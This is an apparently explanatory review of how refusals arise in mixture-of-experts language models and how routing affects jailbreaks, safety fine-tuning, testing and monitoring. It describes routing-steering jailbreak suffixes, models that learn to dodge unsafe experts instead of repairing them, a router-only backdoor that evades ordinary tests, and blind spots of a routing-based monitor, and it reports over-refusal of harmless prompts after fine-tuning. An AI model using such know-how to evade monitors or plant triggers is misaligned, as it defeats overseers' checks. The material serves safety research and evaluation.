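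SteerMoE has better controls than the first version of *SAFEx*. The models kept answering every harmless request, and a judge model rated their writing almost as fluent as before, so general damage is unlikely to explain the lost refusals. However, the refusals in the paired data were stock apologies, so an expert could score highly because it specialises in apologetic wording. Favouring that expert might make the model start an apology even if the expert plays no part in judging whether a request is harmful.

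### The router's choices

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the router handles safety as a separate task with its own small network of experts. If this were right, a model should route a request noticeably differently when it is about to refuse than when it is about to comply. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found instead that routing mostly follows a request's topic, and that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing.

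The order in which models learn makes this plausible. Fayyaz and colleagues report that the developers of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, found that routing decisions settled within the first 1% of pretraining. Safety training comes much later, when the division of labour between experts already exists, so it may change what the experts compute more than which experts run.

A developer can nevertheless build a model in which safety does depend on the router. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built one called SafeMoE. Its experts are LoRA add-ons to Mistral-7B, a dense model with almost no safety training. The researchers trained each expert only on harmful answers in one of up to 18 categories, such as cybercrime. They then froze the experts and trained only the routers, on 800 answers that were both safe and informative. At each layer, the router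 picks two experts for each token and sets how much weight each gets.

On average across the harm categories, GPT-4o judged 17.4% of the base model's answers safe and 90.8% of the full system's. The router only selects and weights what the experts produce, so it can't add content of its own. In this system, choosing well among experts trained only on harmful answers was enough to produce mostly safe ones.

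Further tests show that safety depended heavily on changing experts in the middle of an answer. In a version that used one expert at a time but could change it at every token, 84% of answers were safe. When the router chose one expert at the end of the prompt and kept it for the whole reply, the answers became unsafe. With ordinary LoRA training on the safe and unsafe data together, and no routing, about 9% of answers were safe.

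Hashemzadeh and colleagues also kept the router's training data fixed and changed what the experts had learned. The table gives averages over four categories of harm, on which the base model scored 16.1%. Informativeness is scored from 1 to 10.

| What the experts learned from | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| A fixed refusal | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| 8,000 safe answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |
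| Texts on medicine, finance and other specialist subjects | 15.7% | 2.0 |

With the specialist experts, the same router training left the model about as unsafe as it had been at the start. The router therefore doesn't carry safety alone even here, because it needs experts whose outputs it can combine into a safe answer. (The specialist score may also be too harsh, since the judge's definition of a safe answer required it to be useful or relevant, and these answers mostly weren't.)

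SafeMoE shows that safety can depend on routing. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary models, where experts and router learn together from the start and the experts never specialise in harmful answers. Safety tests of a system like this measure the router and experts together. An automated attack that could only send prompts succeeded 1% of the time on HarmBench and 25% of the time on prompts from four categories of harm. But Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful knowledge stays intact in the experts, so someone with the weights could bypass the router and reach it.

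### Many experts, and parts that are not experts

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, found less concentration. The study, a course project at the University of Hawai'i, covered all 256 experts in Mixtral-8x7B (eight in each of 32 layers) but used only ten harmless and ten harmful prompts.

Siddiky measured importance in two ways. The first was how often the router selected an expert. The second was a gradient score, which estimates how much the model's loss on a text would change if the router's weights for that expert changed slightly. With $w_{e,1}, \dots, w_{e,d}$ for those weights and $L$ for the loss, it is

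$$G_e = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{e,j}} \right|$$

Mixtral spreads its work widely when measured by how often each expert is used. On harmful prompts, the 174 busiest experts accounted for 80% of use, compared with 205 if use were perfectly even. Importance measured by gradient was much more concentrated, with 92 experts accounting for 80%. Harmless prompts gave almost the same numbers. Usage was most uneven in layers 8 to 15, while the gradient scores peaked in the last few layers.

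Most of the 256 experts were about equally active on harmful and harmless prompts: 216 when measured by frequency and 245 when measured by gradient. Eight of the ten experts with the highest gradient scores on harmful prompts were also in the top ten on harmless prompts, so a high gradient score mostly indicates that an expert matters for text in general.

Siddiky then suppressed five experts at a time and counted restricted responses, meaning refusals and other failures to comply, to 100 harmful prompts.

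| How Siddiky chose the five experts | Restricted before | Restricted after | Became unrestricted | Became restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 24 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Gradient | 34 | 22 | 15 | 3 |

The result for experts chosen by frequency is weak. If suppression had no effect and prompts changed at random, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. The two baselines, 24 and 34, come from separate runs and differ by about as much as the supposed effect, so it is unwise to compare the rows.

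The choice of experts is also odd, because harmless prompts either used them more or depended on them more than harmful prompts did. If suppressing these experts reduces refusals, then either experts with no special link to harm contribute to refusing, or losing almost any five experts does some damage. Both explanations fit the view that refusal is spread out. A comparison with randomly chosen experts would help distinguish between them, but Siddiky doesn't report one.

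Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, provide the strongest evidence that refusal arises partly outside the experts. Like Konig and colleagues, they subtracted the direction in a model's activations that drives refusals. Researchers normally calculate this direction from a layer's whole output, which combines the output of the experts with that of attention and earlier layers. Marbut and colleagues also calculated a separate direction from each expert's output, then compared how well subtracting the different directions suppressed refusals.

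With the whole-layer direction, three models complied with 66% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt. A direction from the best single expert across all layers had 78% of that effect on average. When the researchers searched only the layer where the whole-layer direction worked best, the figure fell to 54%. Using the directions of all experts in that layer raised it only to 61%. The rest of the effect there must come from what reaches the layer's output without passing through its experts.

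A system prompt that tells the model to be safe seems to make refusal depend even less on the experts. In Mixtral, the best single expert in the fixed layer had 49% of the whole-layer effect with no system prompt and 1% with a long safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusals a model learned in training, while attention applies the instructions in its prompt. They haven't tested this directly, and OLMoE didn't show the same pattern.

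The 78% figure does not prove that one expert is mainly responsible for recognising harmful requests. The researchers made every expert process every token, including those the router would have sent elsewhere. All experts in a layer receive the same input, so if that input already contains the information that a request is harmful, almost any expert's output may reveal it. The search over layers also had more candidates to choose from, which by itself would tend to improve the best result.

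Their most useful control compares experts that activate at different rates for harmful and harmless prompts, the usual sign of a "safety expert", with other experts chosen at random. The table shows the average compliance rate of models without a system prompt after the researchers subtracted a direction from one expert of each kind.

| Source of the direction | GPT-OSS-20B | Mixtral-8x7B | OLMoE |
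|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed safety experts | 32% | 25% | 27% |
| Random experts | 12% | 23% | 28% |

The supposed safety experts did clearly better than random experts only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral with a system prompt, the random experts did better. These averages are rough because they come from short answers to 25 prompts, but they are reason enough not to call an expert safety-critical based on routing statistics alone.

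### Why the accounts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose an expert runs on 40% of tokens in both harmful and harmless prompts, but pushes towards a refusal only when the request is harmful. Its routing difference is zero, yet removing it would prevent many refusals. Now suppose another expert handles chemistry, and runs on 30% of tokens in harmful prompts and 10% in harmless ones only because the harmful prompts mention more chemicals. It would look like a safety expert, but removing it might not reduce refusals at all. If routing mostly follows topic, both kinds of expert should be common.

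Siddiky's gradient score measures how sensitive the loss on the whole text is to very small changes in the router. Most of that loss has nothing to do with refusing, and the score doesn't cover changes as large as switching an expert off.

Interventions give the most direct evidence because researchers change the model and observe the effect. But they can understate or overstate an expert's role in safety. If either of two experts is enough to produce a refusal, removing only one has no effect, so both look unimportant when tested separately. Removing an expert also sends its tokens to other experts that may handle them badly, and the resulting errors can be mistaken for a loss of safety. It is therefore very important to compare the results with those from removing random experts, and a fluency test is worth including.

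The studies also counted routes at different points. Marbut and colleagues counted them over the last five tokens of the prompt, and Fayyaz and colleagues over the reply. The first method is more likely to find experts that detect harm, and the second to find experts that word a refusal. Marbut and colleagues suggest that they may have found detection experts, whereas *SAFEx* found control experts as well.

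Baseline results for the same unmodified Mixtral model differ across these studies. It refused 71% of harmful requests in *SAFEx*, gave safe responses to 74% on average in the SteerMoE tests, and did not comply with 54% in Marbut and colleagues' tests and 24% or 34% in Siddiky's. The prompts and scoring rules vary so much that a drop of 20 points in one study can't be compared with a drop of 10 in another.

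Some of the disagreement is probably real, because models differ in how specialised their experts are. Marbut and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and high when many do. They calculated it once from the top-ranked expert for each token and once from all the experts the router selected.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Mixtral-8x7B | OLMoE |
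|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Selected for each token | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Parameters per expert | 24.9 million | 176 million | 6.3 million |
| **Entropy, top expert only** | | | |
| No system prompt | 1.42 | 3.17 | 1.66 |
| Short safety prompt | 1.55 | 3.22 | 2.10 |
| Long safety prompt | 1.46 | 3.30 | 2.40 |
| **Entropy, all selected experts** | | | |
| No system prompt | 2.20 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
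| Short safety prompt | 1.96 | 3.28 | 2.90 |
| Long safety prompt | 1.97 | 3.15 | 3.15 |

Mixtral, which has a few very large experts, shows the least specialisation in almost every row. Marbut and colleagues think that having so few experts forces each one to handle many kinds of text. Earlier work on ordinary subjects found a similar difference. Mixtral's developers found no clear experts for particular fields, while OLMoE's developers found some for scientific writing and code. So it makes sense that Siddiky, who studied only Mixtral, found safety spread out, and that routing picked out useful experts only in GPT-OSS, the model with the lowest entropy.

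The lower half of the table weakens the case for concentration even in GPT-OSS. Counting all selected experts, rather than only the top one, raises entropy by 38% on average in GPT-OSS and 44% in OLMoE, but hardly changes it in Mixtral. The GPT-OSS router gives the top expert only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting only the top expert ignores three others that contribute nearly as much. The formula in *SAFEx* likewise assumes one active expert per token in each layer, although Qwen3 uses eight.

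Low specialisation doesn't make a model robust. Mixtral lost more safety than any other model in the SteerMoE results table. With only eight experts in a layer, each handles a large share of the computation, so interfering with even a general-purpose expert can greatly change the model's behaviour. Mixtral also had the weakest refusals to begin with.

None of these studies tested R1. It has many small experts, which may well specialise more than Mixtral's do, and its refusals may depend more on particular experts. But some of its refusal behaviour could sit in its shared experts, which process every token. At least one training method, *SEAL* (2026), trains safety behaviour into a model's shared experts so that it doesn't depend on the router.

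## What a passed test says about routes it did not exercise

Wherever a model's refusals come from, a safety test covers only a small sample of what users will ask. Suppose one prompt in every 5,000 triggers some harmful behaviour, and a tester runs 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the same population. The chance that the test misses the behaviour is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000} \approx e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$$

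so the model would pass about four times out of five. A service that handles a million prompts a day would then produce the behaviour about 200 times a day.

The calculation also works in reverse. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

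If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 0.02% takes about 15,000 prompts with no failures.

None of this depends on the architecture. Dense models can also have rare triggers, and the bound holds for a mixture-of-experts model regardless of its routes, as long as the test prompts are a random sample of real use. But attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and a small change in wording can make a mixture-of-experts model use different weights.

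### Experts that a test rarely reaches

Suppose that in 1% of ordinary prompts, a certain expert is active at the step that determines whether the model refuses. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would include about ten of these. If the model passes all 1,000, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% overall but 26% for these prompts. A jailbreak that routes every request through that expert could therefore succeed about a quarter of the time.

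Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MESA* that safety-related prompts activate a narrow set of experts, while general prompts activate a broad and varied one. Adding blunt harmful requests to the test may therefore activate the same few experts again and leave other routes untested.

One study gives some reason to doubt that untested routes behave like tested ones, although it concerns mathematics, not safety. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they tried 32 alternatives to the route in the final expert layer, each with the same number of experts, and recorded the probability each route gave to the token in the correct solution. They generated the alternatives by adding random noise to the router's scores for its 32 highest-ranked experts.

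They sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes: above 90% (confident), 50% to 90% (ambiguous) and 50% or less (fragile).

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Router's own route was the best | Probability, router's route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

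The choice of route hardly matters on confident tokens. It matters more on fragile tokens, which Yoon and colleagues link to success in hard reasoning. On these, another route in the same model outperformed the chosen one by an average of 20.4 points. The gap was 11.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The size of the gap overstates how badly the router chooses, because the best of 33 routes will beat a typical one even if they differ only by chance. The rankings are more informative. If all 33 routes were equally good, the router's choice would rank first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, it ranked first 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 36.7% of the time. The router therefore does about as well on these tokens as a noisy copy of itself, which is still a poor result because choosing routes is its only function.

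Yoon and colleagues explain this by how training works. Let $s_j$ be the router's score for expert $j$, $g_j$ its gate value, $E_j$ its output, $h$ the combined output of the selected experts and $C$ the loss on the next token. Then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot (E_j - h) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ 0 & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

Training can raise or lower the score of an expert that ran, but it provides no information about whether another expert would have done better. Load balancing doesn't provide this information either, because it depends only on how heavily each expert is used. It may send a token to an underused expert, but it doesn't compare the two experts' results.

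As a check, the researchers trained only the final layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better routes. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose slightly, so at least part of the problem was the routing rather than the experts' abilities. The study changed one layer at a time, looked only at correct solutions, and didn't test refusals. But the first word of a reply to a borderline request may well be a fragile token, in which case the route could determine whether the model refuses or answers.

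### Passing by taking another route

Safety training is limited in the same way, since it corrects only the experts that run on the training prompts. It can also lower its loss without correcting those experts, if the router learns to send harmful prompts to other experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut and found a direct way to test for it.

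Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE to refuse harmful requests disguised by one of three jailbreaks. FlipAttack reverses the text of the request, DeepInception nests it inside stories, and Persuasion adds arguments for it. They then forced the fine-tuned model to process each prompt along the original model's routes, but let it write its reply without that constraint. If fine-tuning had repaired the experts, the original routes should have been safe too. The table gives the share of harmless replies and includes results for RASA, the method that Liang and colleagues propose instead.

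| Attack | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | The same, on the old routes | RASA | The same, on the old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The fine-tuned model would have scored almost perfectly on an ordinary test, but it lost much of its safety when run on the old routes. Running Mixtral on its old routes lowered the share of harmless responses by about 40 points. Fine-tuning also produced a 15% to 18% drop in the use of the experts that successful jailbreaks rely on, as one would expect if the router had learned to avoid them.

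The shortcut explains only part of the improvement. With the old routes restored, the fine-tuned model was still safer than the original, keeping about half of its improvement against DeepInception and about a quarter against FlipAttack, so fine-tuning evidently did some repair. The comparison with RASA is also slightly uneven. RASA changes the routes much less than ordinary fine-tuning does, so restoring the old ones affects it less, whether or not its experts are sound.

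A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Liang and colleagues took the RASA model and restored the original weights of the experts that RASA had repaired. The share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. When they restored the same number of randomly chosen experts instead, it fell only to 92%. Moving only the repaired experts into the original model raised its share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%. The RASA model's safety therefore depends largely on those experts.

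Standard jailbreaks that were not used in training mostly failed against fully fine-tuned models, although one would expect them to work if ordinary fine-tuning leaves faulty experts in place. The figures in the study's appendix imply that these models gave harmless replies to between 68% and 100% of such prompts. But the models were refusing many requests regardless of harm. The Qwen3-30B-A3B versions rejected 50% to 97% of harmless XSTest prompts, and one OLMoE version solved about 1% of GSM8K problems, down from 62%. This fine-tuning seems much cruder than what a large developer would do, so the size of the shortcut in commercial models is an open question.

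Liang and colleagues designed an attack around routing. They searched for meaningless suffixes that would make OLMoE comply with harmful requests while steering the prompt away from the experts that RASA repairs. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% against the fully fine-tuned model and 12% against the model repaired with RASA. Finding such a suffix requires access to the weights. This was one attack on one small model, but it shows that a model can refuse almost every request in a standard test and still comply when someone optimises the prompt to change its route.

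### Three ways to make more routes safe

RASA works with pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing, one in plain words that the model refuses and one as a jailbreak that succeeds. For each expert $e$ in layer $l$ it computes

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain request})$$

and selects the 10% to 15% of experts in each layer with the highest values. It freezes the router, so that training can't go round these experts, and trains them to refuse. Then it freezes the experts and trains the router to give jailbreaks the same average routing as plain requests. The two steps alternate for three rounds.

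When the training data included all three jailbreaks, Qwen3-30B-A3B went from at most 9% harmless replies to 100% on each of them. Training on only one hardly protected the model against the others. The version trained on Persuasion gave harmless replies to none of the FlipAttack prompts and 6% of the DeepInception ones. The repair reaches the experts that the training attacks happen to use, so, like a test, it can miss experts that other attacks use. In X-Teaming, several cooperating models adapt an attack over a long conversation, and even an extended version of RASA resisted it in only about half of cases.

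MESA instead tries to spread safety over more experts, so that losing or avoiding a few matters less. Sun and colleagues rank the experts by how often they run, from $x=0$ for the busiest to $x=1$ for the least used, and score their suitability for safety training as

$$p(x) \propto x(1-x)^2$$

This peaks at $x = 1/3$, among experts that are used fairly often but not the most. The reasoning is that the experts used most on harmful prompts have little left to gain, while rarely used experts are fragile, so even small changes to them damage the model's general ability. The method then assigns safety training to the most suitable experts while keeping close to the original pattern of use, and trains the router to send harmful prompts to those experts.

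On WildJailbreak, MESA raised the share of safe answers from 43.4% to 90.9% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 75.3% to 97.7% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning did nearly as well, at 94.4%, with almost the same general ability. MESA's advantage is clearer against attacks on the router. In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues report that one such attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite succeeded 22.7% of the time after reinforcement learning and never after MESA. The strength of that last result depends on the number of attempts. If an attack failed in all of 20 attempts, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

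*SEAL* adds LoRA adapters only to the shared experts and trains them on 41,251 pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the safe answer in each pair. This changes at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. The last column gives the rate after training when an attacker with access to the weights has also switched off the neurons in the routed experts that respond most to harmful text.

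| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Plain requests, routed neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

For three models, training the shared experts compensated for much of the damage to the routed ones. In Qwen3.5, the training made the model less safe once the attacker had switched neurons off, and the success rate of jailbreaks combined with this interference rose from 38.2% to 49.1%. Qwen3.5's shared expert is about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5's, which may leave it too little capacity to compensate. GLM also became slightly more vulnerable to the combined attack, whose success rate rose from 58.2% to 62.1%. A developer who tested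 only the intact models would have seen an improvement in every one.

The abstract of *SEAL* claims an attack success rate of 4.8% in combination with router-level defences. But that figure comes from an experiment that trained shared and routed experts together in Qwen1.5-MoE, and the paper leaves combinations with router defences to future work.

All three methods reduce general ability only slightly. The scores below are simple averages over five or six benchmarks, which differ between studies, so only the change within a row is informative.

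| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40.7 | 30.2 |
| MESA | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.5 | 67.4 |
| MESA | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| RASA, all three jailbreaks | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| SEAL | DeepSeekMoE-16B | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| SEAL | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The averages leave out some drawbacks. After MESA, Qwen's score on a programming test fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. After RASA, Qwen refused 24% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 5%. The benchmarks behind SEAL's averages don't measure refusals of harmless prompts.

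### One prompt, several routes

The same prompt can take different routes through the same model on different runs or servers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from the left, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Such differences usually stay tiny in a dense model, but in an expert-routed model they can change which of two experts with almost equal scores runs.

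Several things change the order of additions or the scores themselves. A server processes many users' prompts in one batch, and its size can determine which low-level routine does the arithmetic, so a user's route can depend on how many other people are using the service. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert may take from one batch and drop the excess or pass it to another expert, so other people's prompts affect the route directly. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, shifts the scores in the same way on every run, so the compressed model may consistently use routes that the full-precision model doesn't.

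The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, where developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the serving software, then ran the same text through Megatron, the training software. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer.

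Most of these differences had little effect. When two experts are nearly tied for last place, the swap usually affects the least influential of the eight. But a token's probability at least doubled or halved between the two programs about ten times as often as in Qwen3-8B, a dense model. The average KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense model.

To remove the mismatch, Ma and colleagues use routing replay, which records which experts ran during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. This cut the divergence to 0.00075, removing nearly 90% of the excess over the dense model, so route changes were the main cause of that excess. Routing replay slowed training by only 3.45%. Without it, one training run collapsed after 120 steps.

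Other developers have since adopted replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to expert-routed models for stable reinforcement learning. It notes that when a model uses only one expert per token, a flipped routing decision replaces that expert entirely. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for further training finished models, extends replay to whole multi-turn conversations.

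These figures compare two different programs, so they probably overstate how often two runs on one server differ. They are more relevant to an evaluator who tests a model in research software before a company deploys it in different software. They also come from mathematics, so how often a changed route turns a refusal into a harmful answer still needs to be measured.

### What to hold fixed and what to repeat

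An evaluator should test the version that users will get, with the same quantised weights, router biases, serving software, hardware type, batch settings and limits on expert capacity, and list these in the report. Batch composition is harder to hold constant because it depends on traffic. Batches on an idle server overnight differ from those on a busy afternoon, so it makes sense to repeat at least part of the test under a realistic load.

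If two servers give different answers to the same harmful request, the evaluator can use replay to help find the cause, recording the routes on one server and imposing them on the other. If the difference disappears, routing was responsible. The records are small. In the format that *Miles v0.1* uses, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 15 megabytes for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

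Repeating prompts doesn't tighten the bound on rare triggers. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts five times each and sees no failures, the upper bound on the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour is still about 3 in 1,000, despite the 5,000 runs. Using 5,000 different prompts would give the best estimate of the average failure rate for that number of runs. Repeats are useful for measuring how reliably the model refuses a particular request. A tester needs about 150 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound for one request down to 2%.

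The evaluator should also count how often each expert ran at the tokens that bear on refusal. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 of 128 experts in each layer. If a test has 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens, an average expert runs about 31,000 times, but most of those tokens have nothing to do with refusing. At the first token of the reply, an average expert runs only about 62 times, and a rarely used one may not run at all. An evaluator can look for prompts that reach the rarely used experts, including jailbroken and harmless ones, or switch off the busiest experts and rerun the test to see what the others do.

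After any safety fine-tuning, the developer should rerun the harmful prompts on the old routes, as Liang and colleagues did, and also test harmless prompts. A large drop on the old routes suggests the model has learned to avoid its unsafe experts without repairing them. An outside evaluator needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning to do this.

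## What an auditor can learn from routing records

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model produces an exact record of which experts processed each token in each layer as it runs. Developers already save these records for replay, and an auditor could also use them as evidence of what the model was doing.

The records can hold a lot of information. GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so the record of one token holds at most

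$$24 \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}$$

One token's expert selections can carry only a limited amount of information. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) lowers that limit to 206 bits by measuring how often each combination of experts occurs. Identifying the token itself, from the model's vocabulary of 201,088, takes under 18 bits. Routing records could therefore hold information about safety, but also the user's exact words.

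### Flagging requests without reading them

*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for regulators who are not allowed to read prompts or replies. It counts the threads that the graphics processor (GPU) starts for each expert while the model processes the prompt, before it replies. In a check on OLMoE, this count rose linearly with the number of tokens the router sent to the expert, so a regulator can infer the routing totals without access to the router's log.

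If $n_{l,e}$ is the count for expert $e$ in layer $l$, the monitor computes the expert's share of the layer's work,

$$p_{l,e} = \frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}}$$

which makes long and short prompts comparable. It adds four summary figures per layer, such as the share of experts that ran at all. For OLMoE, with 64 experts in each of 16 layers, this gives 1,088 features. Lv and colleagues weight the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across several datasets, discard the weakest, and fit a logistic regression to the rest.

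They always tested the monitor on a dataset left out of training. The table gives the AUC on one type of GPU.

| Model | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | CatHarmfulQA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.982 |
| OLMoE | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.919 | 0.985 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.928 | 0.988 |

A second type of GPU gave similar results. With a fixed alarm threshold, accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98%.

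Lv and colleagues also trained the monitor on plain harmful requests and one kind of jailbreak, then tested it on two other kinds. The AUC was at least 0.954 on both models they tried. However, the harmless prompts in this test had no jailbreak text around them, so the monitor could have succeeded by detecting the unusual format of jailbreaks. Testing it on harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreaks would show whether it did.

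These accuracies come from tests with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which real traffic doesn't have. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it would raise 90 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. A regulator who can't read the flagged requests couldn't tell which alarms were true. Lv and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests the monitor catches at a much lower false-alarm rate.

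The monitor also covers less than the paper's term "harmful behaviour" suggests. It stops recording before the reply begins, so it gives a request the same score whether the model refuses or answers. It therefore measures what users ask for and would miss an agent that deletes files after a harmless instruction.

### Harm or subject matter?

To make the harmless prompts, Lv and colleagues replaced the malicious words in harmful prompts with safe ones and kept the phrasing. This rules out sentence structure as an explanation for the results, but it may change the subject along with the label. Since routes mostly follow topic, the monitor may have learned to recognise dangerous subjects instead of harmful requests. A hypothetical set of average scores shows why this matters:

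| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary subject | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A test that compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one would show a large gap of 0.8, but within each subject, harmful requests score only 0.1 higher than harmless ones. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this monitor would flag a chemist's question about how to store a poison safely but pass a request for a letter to trick an elderly relative out of her savings.

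An experiment to separate harm from subject would need prompts for all four combinations of the two, with different subjects for training and testing. It should also compare the routes when a model refuses a request with those when it answers the same request. Differences in wording alone will change the routes, so the experiment would also need a control made up of refusals unrelated to harm, such as an apology for being unable to open a file.

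In *RASET*, Zhang and colleagues made three models continue the same harmful prompt with a refusal and with a compliant answer, then compared the eight most heavily used experts in each layer. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful prompts.

| Experts in common, out of 8 | Same prompt, refused and answered | Different prompts, both refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.92 | 5.34 |
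| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Changing the prompt affected the routes more than changing the behaviour did, though the difference was small in Qwen3. In a test with harmless prompts, adding an instruction to refuse left at least 7 of the 8 experts unchanged, while switching from coding to translation left about 3 unchanged.

The evidence on harmful intent is weaker. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones and measured how much the routing changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.10, which they call modest. That is more than 40% of the change between random pairs of prompts (about 0.23). Some of the rewrites also changed the subject. For example, a request for help in breaking up a marriage became a question about courting a girl.

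None of this refutes RouteScan, because a small but consistent shift can be enough for a classifier. When Lv and colleagues plotted the routing of paired prompts without using the labels, the harmful and harmless ones largely overlapped, but a projection fitted to the labels separated them well. It is unclear whether that shift reflects harm or vocabulary. Routes do depend on more than vocabulary. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the experts used for the word "bank" were 86% different between a sentence about a river and one about finance. But those sentences also differ in subject, so the example doesn't show whether routes reflect harm.

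Routing records are more clearly useful when someone has tampered with the router. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers froze OLMoE's experts and retrained only its router, so that a trigger in the prompt produced an unwanted behaviour about 99.8% of the time. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed the same, so an ordinary test would have missed the change. The triggered prompts used one expert in each layer unusually often, and switching those experts off reduced the behaviour. An auditor could look for such an expert in records of real traffic, if some of that traffic contains the trigger.

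### Whether a single expert has a describable job

If each expert performed a single function, an auditor could read a routing record as a list of what the model was doing. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how close experts come to performing a single function.

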